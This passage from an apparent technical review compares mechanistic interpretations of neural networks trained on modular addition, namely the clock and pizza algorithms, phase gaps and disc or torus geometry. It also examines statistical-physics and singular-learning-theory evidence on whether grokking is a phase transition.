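The paper then tested how general this is across widths and training settings. In 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, a single wave fitted the neurons' inputs better as width increased. Replacing every first-layer neuron with its fitted simple version left accuracy at 100% over most of a large grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. In deeper layers of transformers, this replacement worked only when the fit also included waves in a + b.

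The paper argues that all these networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates. When the modulus is 66, some frequencies give exact groups. Frequency 22, for instance, groups residues by their remainder modulo 3. All the architectures learned these frequencies more often than others, which is good evidence that they have something in common.

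This common template is broad, though. The paper notes that any neuron with a sinusoidal response meets its conditions, and it compares clocks and pizzas to different implementations of one search procedure. Two networks can share the template and still combine their inputs differently, so the claim that they use one algorithm at this level of description doesn't conflict with the measurements of Zhong and colleagues.

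In about a quarter of the MLPs trained with a modulus of 91, the paper reports what it calls fine-tuning neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency. One neuron combined frequencies 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7. Removing a cluster of four such neurons barely changed the network's accuracy. Such neurons would lower a layer's mean IPR without indicating a different algorithm.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, argues that both kinds of transformer contain both patterns, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in a + b in later layers and in the logits. If so, the clock and the pizza are stages of one computation.

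### Discs and tori

In their later work, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study all neurons of one frequency together. Suppose there are m simple neurons. Writing θ for the angle of a residue at that frequency, the input to neuron i expands to

$$\cos\theta_a\cos\phi^L_i-\sin\theta_a\sin\phi^L_i+\cos\theta_b\cos\phi^R_i-\sin\theta_b\sin\phi^R_i$$

Every neuron therefore receives a weighted sum of cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. Their theorem that the inputs form a disc or a torus follows from this expansion.

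If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the terms pair up. With X for the sum of the two cosines and Y for the sum of the two sines, the input to neuron i is

$$X\cos\phi_i-Y\sin\phi_i$$

Only X and Y remain. They are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so all p² pairs of inputs lie on a disc. The matrix of inputs to the m neurons has rank 2.

If the phases are independent, all four quantities remain and the table has rank 4. Two independent angles then describe each pair, so the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc, which is why Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the two shapes as members of one family.

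The theorem needs two small corrections. It should require at least four neurons instead of two, because rank 4 is impossible with fewer. Equal phases are also sufficient but not necessary for rank 2, because a constant phase gap in every neuron, such as 60°, gives a shifted disc.

Rank is also too strict for trained networks, because even slight variation in the phase gap raises it from 2 to 4. The share of variance in the midpoint's two coordinates, (1 + r)/2, is more informative because it changes gradually.

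Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue from the theorem that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. In the clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, the point at angle θ_a + θ_b already exists after the attention step. Sums of simple neurons' waves can't produce this point, so the clock can't occur if the first layer consists of simple neurons.

Most of this conclusion comes from the assumption, not the theorem. If every neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, then by definition nothing has multiplied the two inputs yet. The conclusion also rules out less than it seems to, because the first layer of neurons can still do the multiplication, and independent phases then give exactly the logits of a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues even propose that all four architectures approximate the clock's multiplication step, which turns the points for a and b into the point for their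 sum.

### Which phases do trained networks have?

To find out how common discs and tori are, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of the four architectures. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most, after reordering the residues. They call the distribution over all 59 × 59 pairs a phase alignment distribution. As a check, they repeated the analysis using the center of mass of each neuron's activation instead of its maximum.

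The distance of a neuron's preferred pair from the diagonal a = b indicates its phase gap. Each step is 360°/59, or about 6°. The largest possible distance is 29 steps, and neurons with random phases would average about 15.

The neurons lay on the diagonal with added embeddings, were concentrated near it with a modest spread under constant or learned attention, and were spread widely with concatenated embeddings. By this measure, the transformer with learned attention, which supposedly uses the clock algorithm, is almost the same as the one with constant attention.

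They also applied principal component analysis to the original Models A and B from Zhong and colleagues. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to neurons of one frequency, and the points filled a disc. Because these were the original models, differences in training can't explain the result. The filled disc is the stronger evidence against a clock, because a clock's points would lie on the disc's edge. Finding only two directions wouldn't exclude a clock, since the point at angle θ_a + θ_b also has two coordinates.

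For deeper networks, the group used topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Betti numbers count the holes in a shape by dimension:

| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Enclosed voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Strictly speaking, a set of 3,481 separate points has no holes, so a program connects nearby points, gradually increases the distance that counts as near, and keeps the holes that last. The researchers did this for 100 seeds of each model with one, two or three hidden layers. In the first layer, networks with added embeddings and both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, while concatenated networks formed tori. In later layers and in the logits, all of them moved towards circles.

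The program also classified some logits as discs, but every such case the group checked by hand was an error caused by a hole too small for the program to find. This makes the method somewhat less reliable for this comparison, because it could also mistake a clock with noisy points for a disc if the points filled the hole.

### How similar are the two kinds of transformer?

The group compared its distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 1.41 in the version used here. The table lists the MMD for the neurons' preferred pairs, for their distance from the diagonal, and for the two measures of Zhong and colleagues.

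| Architectures compared | Preferred pair | Distance from diagonal, by maximum | Distance from diagonal, by center of mass | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
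| Concatenated embeddings and constant attention | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Concatenated embeddings and learned attention | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair in every column. The differences between them are still statistically significant, but the group drew 20,000 neurons from each architecture to compare preferred pairs, and a sample that large can make even small differences significant. The sample included about 28 neurons per network, and treating neurons from the same network as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

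Gradient symmetricity is the exception to the near-match, with an MMD of 0.77, more than half the maximum. The group labels this difference extremely strong in its table, but in the text it describes the two as very close under all metrics. The group computed the measure for all 205,379 triples instead of a random 100, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Networks with learned attention covered a wide range of values, and neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separated them from networks with constant attention.

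The MMD reflects how well two distributions can be told apart more than how far apart they are, because the group adjusted the scale of each comparison to the typical distance between its data points. Networks with added embeddings always have a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1. If networks with constant attention all scored 0.99, as Model A did, the two kinds of network would be easy to separate and the MMD would be large, even though the difference hardly matters.

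In the center-of-mass column, both transformers are slightly closer to concatenated networks than to networks with added embeddings, which also complicates the claim that they are nearly the same as the latter. The safest reading is that their phases are mostly but not perfectly aligned, and that the two kinds of attention produce a similar spread.

Gradient symmetricity separates the networks even though phases don't, which needs explaining. Model B shows the discrepancy in a single network. If its neurons' inputs form a disc with r near 1 and attention only adds the embeddings in fixed proportions, its gradient symmetricity should also be near 1, but it was 0.33.

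Attention is the most likely reason. Changing an embedding also changes the attention weights, an effect that the gradient includes but a neuron's preferred pair doesn't reveal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some direct evidence of multiplication by attention. In transformers with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons had a wave in a + b in addition to their two simple waves, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. The residual connection also carries the output of attention past the neurons to the logits, so analyzing only the neurons could miss part of the computation. It is also possible that other frequencies of Model B look different from the one shown.

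The neurons' activity also doesn't determine how the logits behave. The group notes that total activity in Model B's neurons falls as the inputs move apart, and infers that the model's logits must depend on a − b too. But Yip and colleagues found networks with equal phases whose weaker second waves almost cancelled this dependence. Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 also allows only a modest dependence.

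### Differences in training

Apart from the analysis of Models A and B, the two groups examined networks trained under different conditions:

| Condition | Zhong and colleagues, main experiments | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rate | anywhere from 0 to 1 | only 0 and 1 |
| Share of the table | 80% | 90% |
| Batch | whole training set | 59 pairs |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam |
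| Regularization | weight decay of 2 | L2 penalty of 0.000001 (constant attention) or 0.000025 (learned attention) |
| Hidden neurons | 512 at the default width | 512 or 1,024 |
| Role of sparsity | circularity of at least 99.5% | neurons grouped by strongest frequency |

The two forms of regularization work differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the L2 penalties are very weak. Strong weight decay could matter because it removes parts of a network that contribute little. It may, for example, favor one method of combining the inputs where weak regularization allows a mixture, though no experiment has tested this.

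The size of the hidden layer may matter too. Different appendices of the later paper give 512 and 1,024 neurons, the larger being twice the default of Zhong and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks need a higher attention rate to become clocks, so some of the later networks with learned attention may have been closer to the boundary, or on the pizza side of it. But they always widened the embedding and the hidden layer together, and the embedding was the same size in both studies, so their finding may not apply here.

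The later comparison of attention isn't perfectly controlled either, because the networks with learned attention had 25 times the L2 penalty and three times the learning rate of those with constant attention. It also included only the two ends of the range, so it can't show whether anything changes abruptly in between.

### One order parameter or two?

If Zhong and colleagues are right, networks that have learned modular addition can be in either of two phases, both sparse in the Fourier basis. Sparsity could then mark the change from memorizing to generalizing, but the change of algorithm would need a separate order parameter. One minus the gradient symmetricity has the right form, since it is near zero for pizzas and clearly positive for clocks. Distance irrelevance is less suitable because it is undefined for the ideal clock, and its value for networks close to that ideal depends on noise.

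If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, constant and learned attention don't produce separate phases, and one order parameter is enough for both. Concatenated networks would still differ from the rest in their phase gaps, which sparsity doesn't measure, so a complete description of the four architectures would need a second number. That number needn't be an order parameter, because a network either adds its embeddings or concatenates them, with no intermediate setting that could produce a transition.

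The two positions make different predictions for intermediate attention rates. A direct test would train networks across the whole range of attention rates, without a circularity filter, and record sparsity, phase gaps and gradient symmetricity for each. If the phase gaps stay small throughout while gradient symmetricity falls, the algorithms differ in what attention does before the neurons, and neither the power spectrum of the weights nor the phases of the neurons would be enough to detect the difference.

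## Tests from statistical physics

Asking whether modular addition needs one order parameter or two assumes that the changes in these networks are phase transitions. A steep training curve is not enough to show that they are, and several groups have tried to show it with methods from physics.

### What makes an order parameter

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for an order parameter in grokking than for a progress measure, which only has to change along with learning. An order parameter should be connected to the mechanism and change more sharply as width, data or compute grows. It is most convincing if it differs from the quantity being explained, because a jump in test accuracy alone may be a property of the test.

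Bi and colleagues test for a phase transition by measuring a quantity inside the network as they vary the modulus p, which serves as the system size, and the training fraction, which is the control variable. They plot the quantity against the training fraction for each p and check whether the curves get steeper as p grows, whether they cross at a common training fraction, and whether fluctuations near that fraction keep growing with p. The claim of a phase transition would fail if any of the three answers were no.

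They chose p over width or depth because a wider or deeper network is a different learner, whereas a larger p leaves the network and the type of task unchanged. They used only primes because a composite modulus adds structure, such as the remainders modulo its factors.

### Competing minima in a two-layer network

Rubin and colleagues approach the question theoretically. They train Gromov's network on the full addition table with squared error. They add random noise to each training step and train until the network reaches equilibrium, where the probability of any given set of weights no longer changes.

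In a very wide network, the neurons become statistically independent. The probability of a neuron's input weights is then proportional to e^(−S), where S is called the action, so likely weights are those with a low action. Let Φ_k be the squared size of the Fourier coefficient at frequency k in the weights for the first input, and Ψ_k the same for the second input. The action is a sum over frequencies, and each nonzero frequency contributes p times

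$$\tfrac12\Phi_k+\tfrac12\Psi_k-uE^2\,\Phi_k\Psi_k+\tfrac{\gamma}{6}\left(\Phi_k^3+\Psi_k^3\right),\qquad u=\frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2}{N\sigma^4}$$

Here E is the proportion of the target the network still gets wrong, σ² is the strength of the noise, N is the number of neurons, and σ_a² sets the typical size of the output weights. The first two terms come from weight decay, which favors small weights. The third favors neurons with power at the same frequency in both inputs, which is needed to produce a wave in a + b. The last is an extra penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit.

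All minima of the action have Φ_k = Ψ_k. Calling this common value x reduces the expression to

$$x-uE^2x^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{3}x^3$$

For small x the first term dominates, so x = 0 is a minimum at any noise level. If the noise is low enough, the second term creates another minimum at a larger x. This minimum falls to the level of the first when uE² reaches √(4γ/3), where it lies at x = √(3/γ), well away from zero. The most likely value of x therefore jumps, which makes the transition first-order. For the parameters that Rubin and colleagues use, and with E still at 1, this condition gives a noise level of about 0.24, compared with the 0.227 they found by solving the full equations.

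*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the continuous alternative with the standard action Am²/2 + Bm⁴/4, where m is the order parameter and B is positive. The minimum is at zero while A is positive. When A turns negative, the minima move continuously from zero to ±√(−A/B). As A approaches zero from above, the action flattens around m = 0, so fluctuations grow and give advance warning of the transition. In the modular addition theory, the weight-decay term stays constant, so the minimum at zero never flattens.

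Rubin and colleagues name three phases. For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons they are:

| Phase | Noise σ² | Likely values of x | Remaining error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian feature learning (GFL) | above 0.227 | near zero | about 1 |
| First mixture phase (GMFL-I) | 0.227 to 0.175 | near zero or near the new minimum | falls to about 0.7 |
| Second mixture phase (GMFL-II) | below 0.175 | near the new minimum | keeps falling |

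They compare the middle phase to droplets in water vapor. It lasts over a range of noise levels because the neurons that learn a wave reduce E, which reduces the reward for the others. The two minima stay equally deep only if uE² stays constant, so E has to fall in proportion to σ². By this calculation, E drops by 23% across the middle phase, less than the 30% they report.

### Which Fourier component orders

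The order parameter in this theory is the power at any single nonzero frequency k in one neuron's input weights. For prime p, multiplying every residue by the same nonzero number turns one frequency into another without changing the task, so the action has the same form for every nonzero k.

The theory also explains why the network generalizes so poorly before the transition. At that stage, the network favors none of the (p−1)² combinations of a nonzero frequency for a and a nonzero frequency for b, although only the p−1 combinations with matching frequencies are useful for addition. It therefore needs on the order of p² examples, which is the size of the whole addition table.

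In this theory, Fourier components can gain power without neurons becoming sparse in frequency. Each frequency has its own terms in the action, so the growth of one does not suppress another. Taken literally, the theory predicts that every neuron in the last phase carries all frequencies with equal power, so its IPR is as low as possible even though every Fourier component has ordered. Trained networks instead tend to have one main frequency per neuron.

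This mismatch probably comes from the extra penalty, which Rubin and colleagues chose because it keeps the frequencies separate. They report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty, the sum of the sixth powers of the weights, which does link the frequencies. For the same total power, this penalty is about six times as large for a neuron with many waves of random phase as for one with a single wave, so it would favor sparse neurons.

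The theory doesn't fix the phases of the two input waves. If all combinations of phases are equally likely, the phase gaps are spread over the whole circle, and the earlier phase-gap calculation gives clock-like logits. Squared error also favors clock-like logits, because it penalizes the false peaks of a pizza-like network even when the network ranks the right answer first. The theory doesn't extend directly to networks that share weights between the inputs, since the derivation depends on shifting a and b separately. It therefore describes a transition into clock-like networks and explains little about pizza-like ones.

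Its connection to grokking is also indirect. The network trains on the full table, so there are no unseen pairs, and Rubin and colleagues treat the sudden fall in E as the counterpart of grokking. The noise levels above come from solving the theory's equations. The group's main test on trained networks used a different task, a cubic polynomial. In that test, an ensemble of 200 networks showed a transition near σ² = 0.18 that became sharper as the researchers scaled up the system, as the theory predicts.

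### A finite-size experiment

Bi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional representations, using AdamW for up to 40,000 steps. Their main experiment on addition covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 6,500 runs.

Their order parameter is the head-tail contrast. They collect the network's last hidden representation for up to 7,600 unseen pairs, averaged over the positions of the input symbols, and find the independent directions in which it varies. If q₁ is the share of the variance in the strongest direction, q₂ the share in the next, and so on, the contrast is

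$$m=\ln\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4+q_5}{q_6+q_7+\dots+q_{128}}$$

It is large when five directions account for nearly all the variance. Bi and colleagues average it over the last 40 checkpoints of each run, so it describes the state at the end of training.

They considered using Fourier amplitudes instead but decided against it. A Fourier measure requires choosing a basis for the task in advance and depends on a particular account of how the network works. The head-tail contrast requires neither. This is an advantage for multiplication, where the ordinary Fourier spectrum looks flat unless one lists the residues in logarithmic order. However, the choice weakens the link to mechanism that *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends, and the book points out that the right harmonic structure for modular addition is known in advance.

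To locate the transition, they use a version of the Binder cumulant, which summarizes how a quantity varies between runs:

$$U_4=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets denote averages over the seeds. Near a phase transition, curves of U₄ for different sizes should cross at the same value of the control variable, because the system looks the same at every scale there. For a magnet, U₄ also has known values in each phase. The head-tail contrast lacks the up-down symmetry that produces those values, so Bi and colleagues call their version "Binder-like" and rely mainly on the crossings.

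They then repeated the addition experiment with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

| Result for addition | 13 primes, wide range | 6 primes, near the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage over a smooth crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U₄, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

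The contrast curves got steeper as p increased. The crossings showed no significant drift with size within the first or second experiment, although the estimate rose from 0.390 in the first to 0.418 in the second. The first experiment had no training fractions between 0.35 and 0.40, so its estimate depends on interpolation. Bi and colleagues also kept only the main group of crossings, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than an average over all of them would.

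Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the wide-range experiment, with crossings at 0.465 and 0.431. A separate estimate for addition, made the same way, was 0.411.

### Is it a smooth crossover?

A smooth crossover can produce a curve that is steep at every size tested but never becomes a jump. As p grows, the variation between runs would level off in a crossover but keep growing at a true transition.

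Bi and colleagues fitted both patterns to the height of the peak in this variation, using a power of p for one and a formula proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off, for the other. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a measure of accuracy with a penalty for each parameter. Both formulas have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on accuracy. If each prime supplies one peak, an AIC difference of 11.4 means that the squared error of the power law was 2.4 times smaller, and a difference of 16.8 over six primes means that it was about 16 times smaller.

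This is good evidence against that particular crossover, but a power law can easily fit better than the formula that levels off, because that formula's growth can only slow as p increases. A power law could also fit these data better than a crossover in which the variation first accelerates and then levels off somewhere beyond p = 397. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative.

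The limit of 40,000 steps could also affect the boundary. Power and colleagues found that slightly reducing the data can greatly increase the time to generalization, so some runs just below the boundary may have needed more steps. Each batch contains 512 pairs, so at a training fraction of 0.4 the step limit allows well over 10,000 passes through the data for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397. Repeating the experiment with a larger limit would show whether the crossing moves.

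### First-order or continuous?

A strongly negative minimum of U₄ usually suggests a first-order transition, because it can arise when some runs are in one phase and some in the other. But the distribution of values across seeds had only one peak, even at the two largest primes. Bi and colleagues therefore leave the order of the transition unresolved.

The negative minimum is hard to reconcile with the plotted values. Near the transition, the average contrast in the main experiment is between roughly 6 and 11. If every seed were in that range, U₄ would be between 0.53 and 0.67. For positive values, U₄ can be negative only if some seeds have more than three times the contrast of others. A few extreme seeds at the largest primes might explain the negative minimum. The calculation may instead have subtracted the mean first, which the formula above does not do. The raw values for each seed would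 be enough to find out.

The absence of two peaks is also weaker evidence against Rubin and colleagues than it may seem. In their mixed phase, the same network contains both kinds of neuron, so different seeds could look similar. A better test would be a histogram of Fourier power across neurons, like the IPR histograms of Doshi and colleagues, at training fractions close to the crossing.

The two groups also take different limits. In the theory, the number of neurons grows 16-fold and the noise falls to a quarter each time p doubles, whereas in the experiment the network stays the same size as p grows. A transition could be first-order in one limit and continuous in the other.

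### The head-tail contrast with several circles

The contrast doesn't use a Fourier basis, but it shares a problem with Fourier sparsity, which is that its value depends on the number of key frequencies. In an idealized case, suppose a trained network represents the sum on K circles of equal strength, one for each key frequency. Each circle takes up two directions, so the variance is divided equally among 2K directions. With K = 3, the numerator includes five of the six directions and the denominator includes one, so the contrast is ln 5, or about 1.61. With K = 5, each includes five directions, and the contrast is zero.

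| Representation | First 3 directions against the rest | First 5 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal circles | 1.10 | no tail | no tail |
| 3 equal circles | 0 | 1.61 | no tail |
| 4 equal circles | −0.51 | 0.51 | no tail |
| 5 equal circles | −0.85 | 0 | no tail |
| 6 equal circles | −1.10 | −0.34 | 1.61 |
| All 128 directions equal | −3.73 | −3.20 | −2.47 |

"No tail" means that the denominator contains only noise, so the contrast can be very large. All the networks with circles could have perfect accuracy. The contrast therefore depends on the number of frequencies, as the participation ratio does, but it changes abruptly when the circles no longer fit into the first five directions.

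The contrast also can't distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm multiplies each point by a distance that depends on a − b, which shrinks both directions of a circle equally. The shares of the variance stay the same, so K equal pizza circles give the same contrast as K equal clock circles.

Some networks have several nearly equal circles. 575-lab lists eight main singular values for the embedding of its p = 113 transformer, two for each of its four key frequencies, ranging from 6.19 to 4.63. Squaring them gives the variances, and these eight directions alone would have a contrast of about 0.9. Including the small amount of power at other frequencies lowers the contrast to about 0.6.

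Those values are far below the 6 to 11 that Bi and colleagues plot. At a contrast of 6, the first five directions hold 99.75% of the variance, and at 11 they hold 99.998%. This rules out three equal circles, because even at 6 a third circle could have at most a tenth of the radius of two equal main ones. Bi and colleagues' networks must therefore have either very few strong circles or some other direction that dominates the variance. The comparison isn't exact, because 575-lab's figures describe an embedding and theirs describe a later layer.

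If so few directions matter, the contrast could depend heavily on the 0.000001 that Bi and colleagues add to the variance in every direction to keep the calculation stable. With five or fewer real directions and no other noise, the denominator would be the sum of 123 of these additions. The contrast would then be about 9 for a total variance of 1 and 11.3 for a total variance of 10, and would measure the overall size of the representation instead of its concentration. Real networks have some noise in the remaining directions, so the effect is probably smaller. Changing the added amount would be an easy way to check.

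A cutoff of three directions led to the same conclusions as a cutoff of five, while a cutoff of ten weakened the separation. This is consistent with a small number of strong directions. Counting the key frequencies in the same networks would show whether the contrast rises because the networks learn to add or because they use fewer circles.

### Two other proposals

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, propose a simpler order parameter, the sum of all squared weights. They trained 30 copies of Gromov's network on half the addition table for p = 97, and all reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. The sum varied most between runs at epoch 118, while average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145.

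They treat training time as the counterpart of temperature and weight decay as that of a magnetic field. To study scaling, they place strongly interacting neurons next to each other on a line, merge neighbors in pairs, and measure how the interactions change. The exponents calculated this way are within 1 to 10% of direct measurements.

The agreement is interesting, but the order parameter is weak because, as Chen and colleagues note, the sum is not close to zero on either side of the transition. Training time also isn't a true control parameter. One of the merging step's two growth factors is negative (−1.62), and an ordinary scaling exponent can't produce a negative factor, so at best an exponent describes its magnitude. By contrast, Bi and colleagues found that one of their exponents ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared, and they made no claim about its value.

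*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses network width as the system size. It reports an effective dimension that falls below 1 at about the time of grokking, for both p = 47 and p = 59. Runs that grokked separated from the others 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy rose. But the crossing is clear only when epochs are counted from each run's own grokking point, so it isn't fully independent evidence of when the change happens.

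### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides a measure, the local learning coefficient λ, that involves neither frequencies nor directions. The coefficient describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Among all weight settings near a trained network, the fraction with a loss within ε of the network's own shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

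For example, if a network has two weights x and y and its loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x², y doesn't matter, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Twice λ is therefore an effective number of weights that the loss constrains.

The coefficient matters for grokking because of a quantity called the free energy. For n training examples and an average loss L, it is approximately

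$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n$$

The Bayesian posterior concentrates on solutions with low free energy. If a memorizing solution and a generalizing one fit the training data equally well, the posterior will concentrate on the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ once the number of training examples n is large enough. The switch can be abrupt, like a first-order transition. But it occurs as the amount of data increases, and doesn't predict when gradient descent will move from one solution to the other.

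Researchers estimate λ by starting from the trained weights, taking many small random steps that stay near them, and measuring how much the average loss rises. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found that changing the procedure's settings changed the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude. Estimates can therefore be compared safely only within a study that keeps the settings fixed.

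### Measurements for modular addition

The hackathon project *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) compared networks that had learned addition with networks that had memorized a random operation. The estimated learning coefficient was about 8p for addition. For the random operation it was about 0.8p², roughly proportional to the number of memorized examples, at least up to p = 25. At p = 25, the two fits give about 200 and 500. Memorizing is thus more complex than adding, and the gap widens with p.

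They also estimated the coefficient during training and found that it followed validation performance, even though the calculation uses only training data. A reader objected in the comments that the curve doesn't clearly show where generalization begins, and that falling training loss could explain the curve's rise.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes, as in the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for p = 53 and estimated λ before and after grokking for the 168 that grokked. The change in free energy was only weakly related to the time grokking took.

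That is a limited test of the analogy. The speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada measured the difference between the states and left the barrier to future work. There also seems to be a sign error, because the printed formula predicts a rising line and the fitted line falls.

Cullen and colleagues show most clearly how the estimate of λ changes during training. They trained Gromov's type of network with p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, and averaged the results over 100 seeds. The estimate rose to a peak while the network was still memorizing, then fell as validation accuracy rose. It kept falling for a while after accuracy reached its maximum, much as Gromov's IPR kept rising. They interpret this as a move from a complex solution to a simpler one.

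Their formulas don't support this interpretation as well as their measurements do. For a generalizing network with N distinct neurons, the formula is N(3p−1)/2, which gives 80,896 for this network. The formula for a memorizing network gives a range from 2,783 to 27,136. Taken at face value, these results would make the generalizing solution the more complex one, probably because the memorizing formula assumes a frozen first layer and counts only the output weights. The generalizing network would be certain to have the lower value only if it behaved as if it had fewer than about 35 distinct neurons, which Cullen and colleagues allow for in principle but do not show.

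The studies also found different effects of width. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of neurons. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only a slight increase, although their largest network had more than three times as many weights as their smallest. Differences in architecture or sampling settings could explain the discrepancy.

### Frequencies and algorithms

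Only Panickssery and Vaintrob compared the coefficient with the number of frequencies. Their networks for p = 53 had between four and seven circles, and their estimates of the coefficient were all within about 10% of each other. With equal circles, the participation ratio would rise by 75% over that range, and the head-tail contrast would fall from 0.51 to −0.59. If this result holds up, the coefficient can identify networks that have learned to add, regardless of how many frequencies they use.

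The evidence is thin, however. It comes from a handful of runs at the largest prime they tried, and they say their estimates become noisier for primes above 50. They also expect the coefficient to be independent of the number of circles only for a middle range of regularization strengths, and to increase with the number of circles when regularization is strong.

None of the three studies compared clocks with pizzas. Panickssery and Vaintrob planned a later post on telling the two apart, but their estimates of the coefficient don't distinguish them. Cullen and colleagues' formula depends only on p and the number of distinct neurons, not on the number of frequencies or the phase gap. It also applies to networks that reproduce the one-hot targets exactly, which a pizza-like network with false peaks doesn't do.

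An experiment could estimate the coefficient for transformers with different attention rates that all have full accuracy and the same number of frequencies. Sampling would be the difficulty, because settings that work well for constant attention may not work for learned attention. A difference between the estimates could therefore come from the sampler instead of the algorithm.
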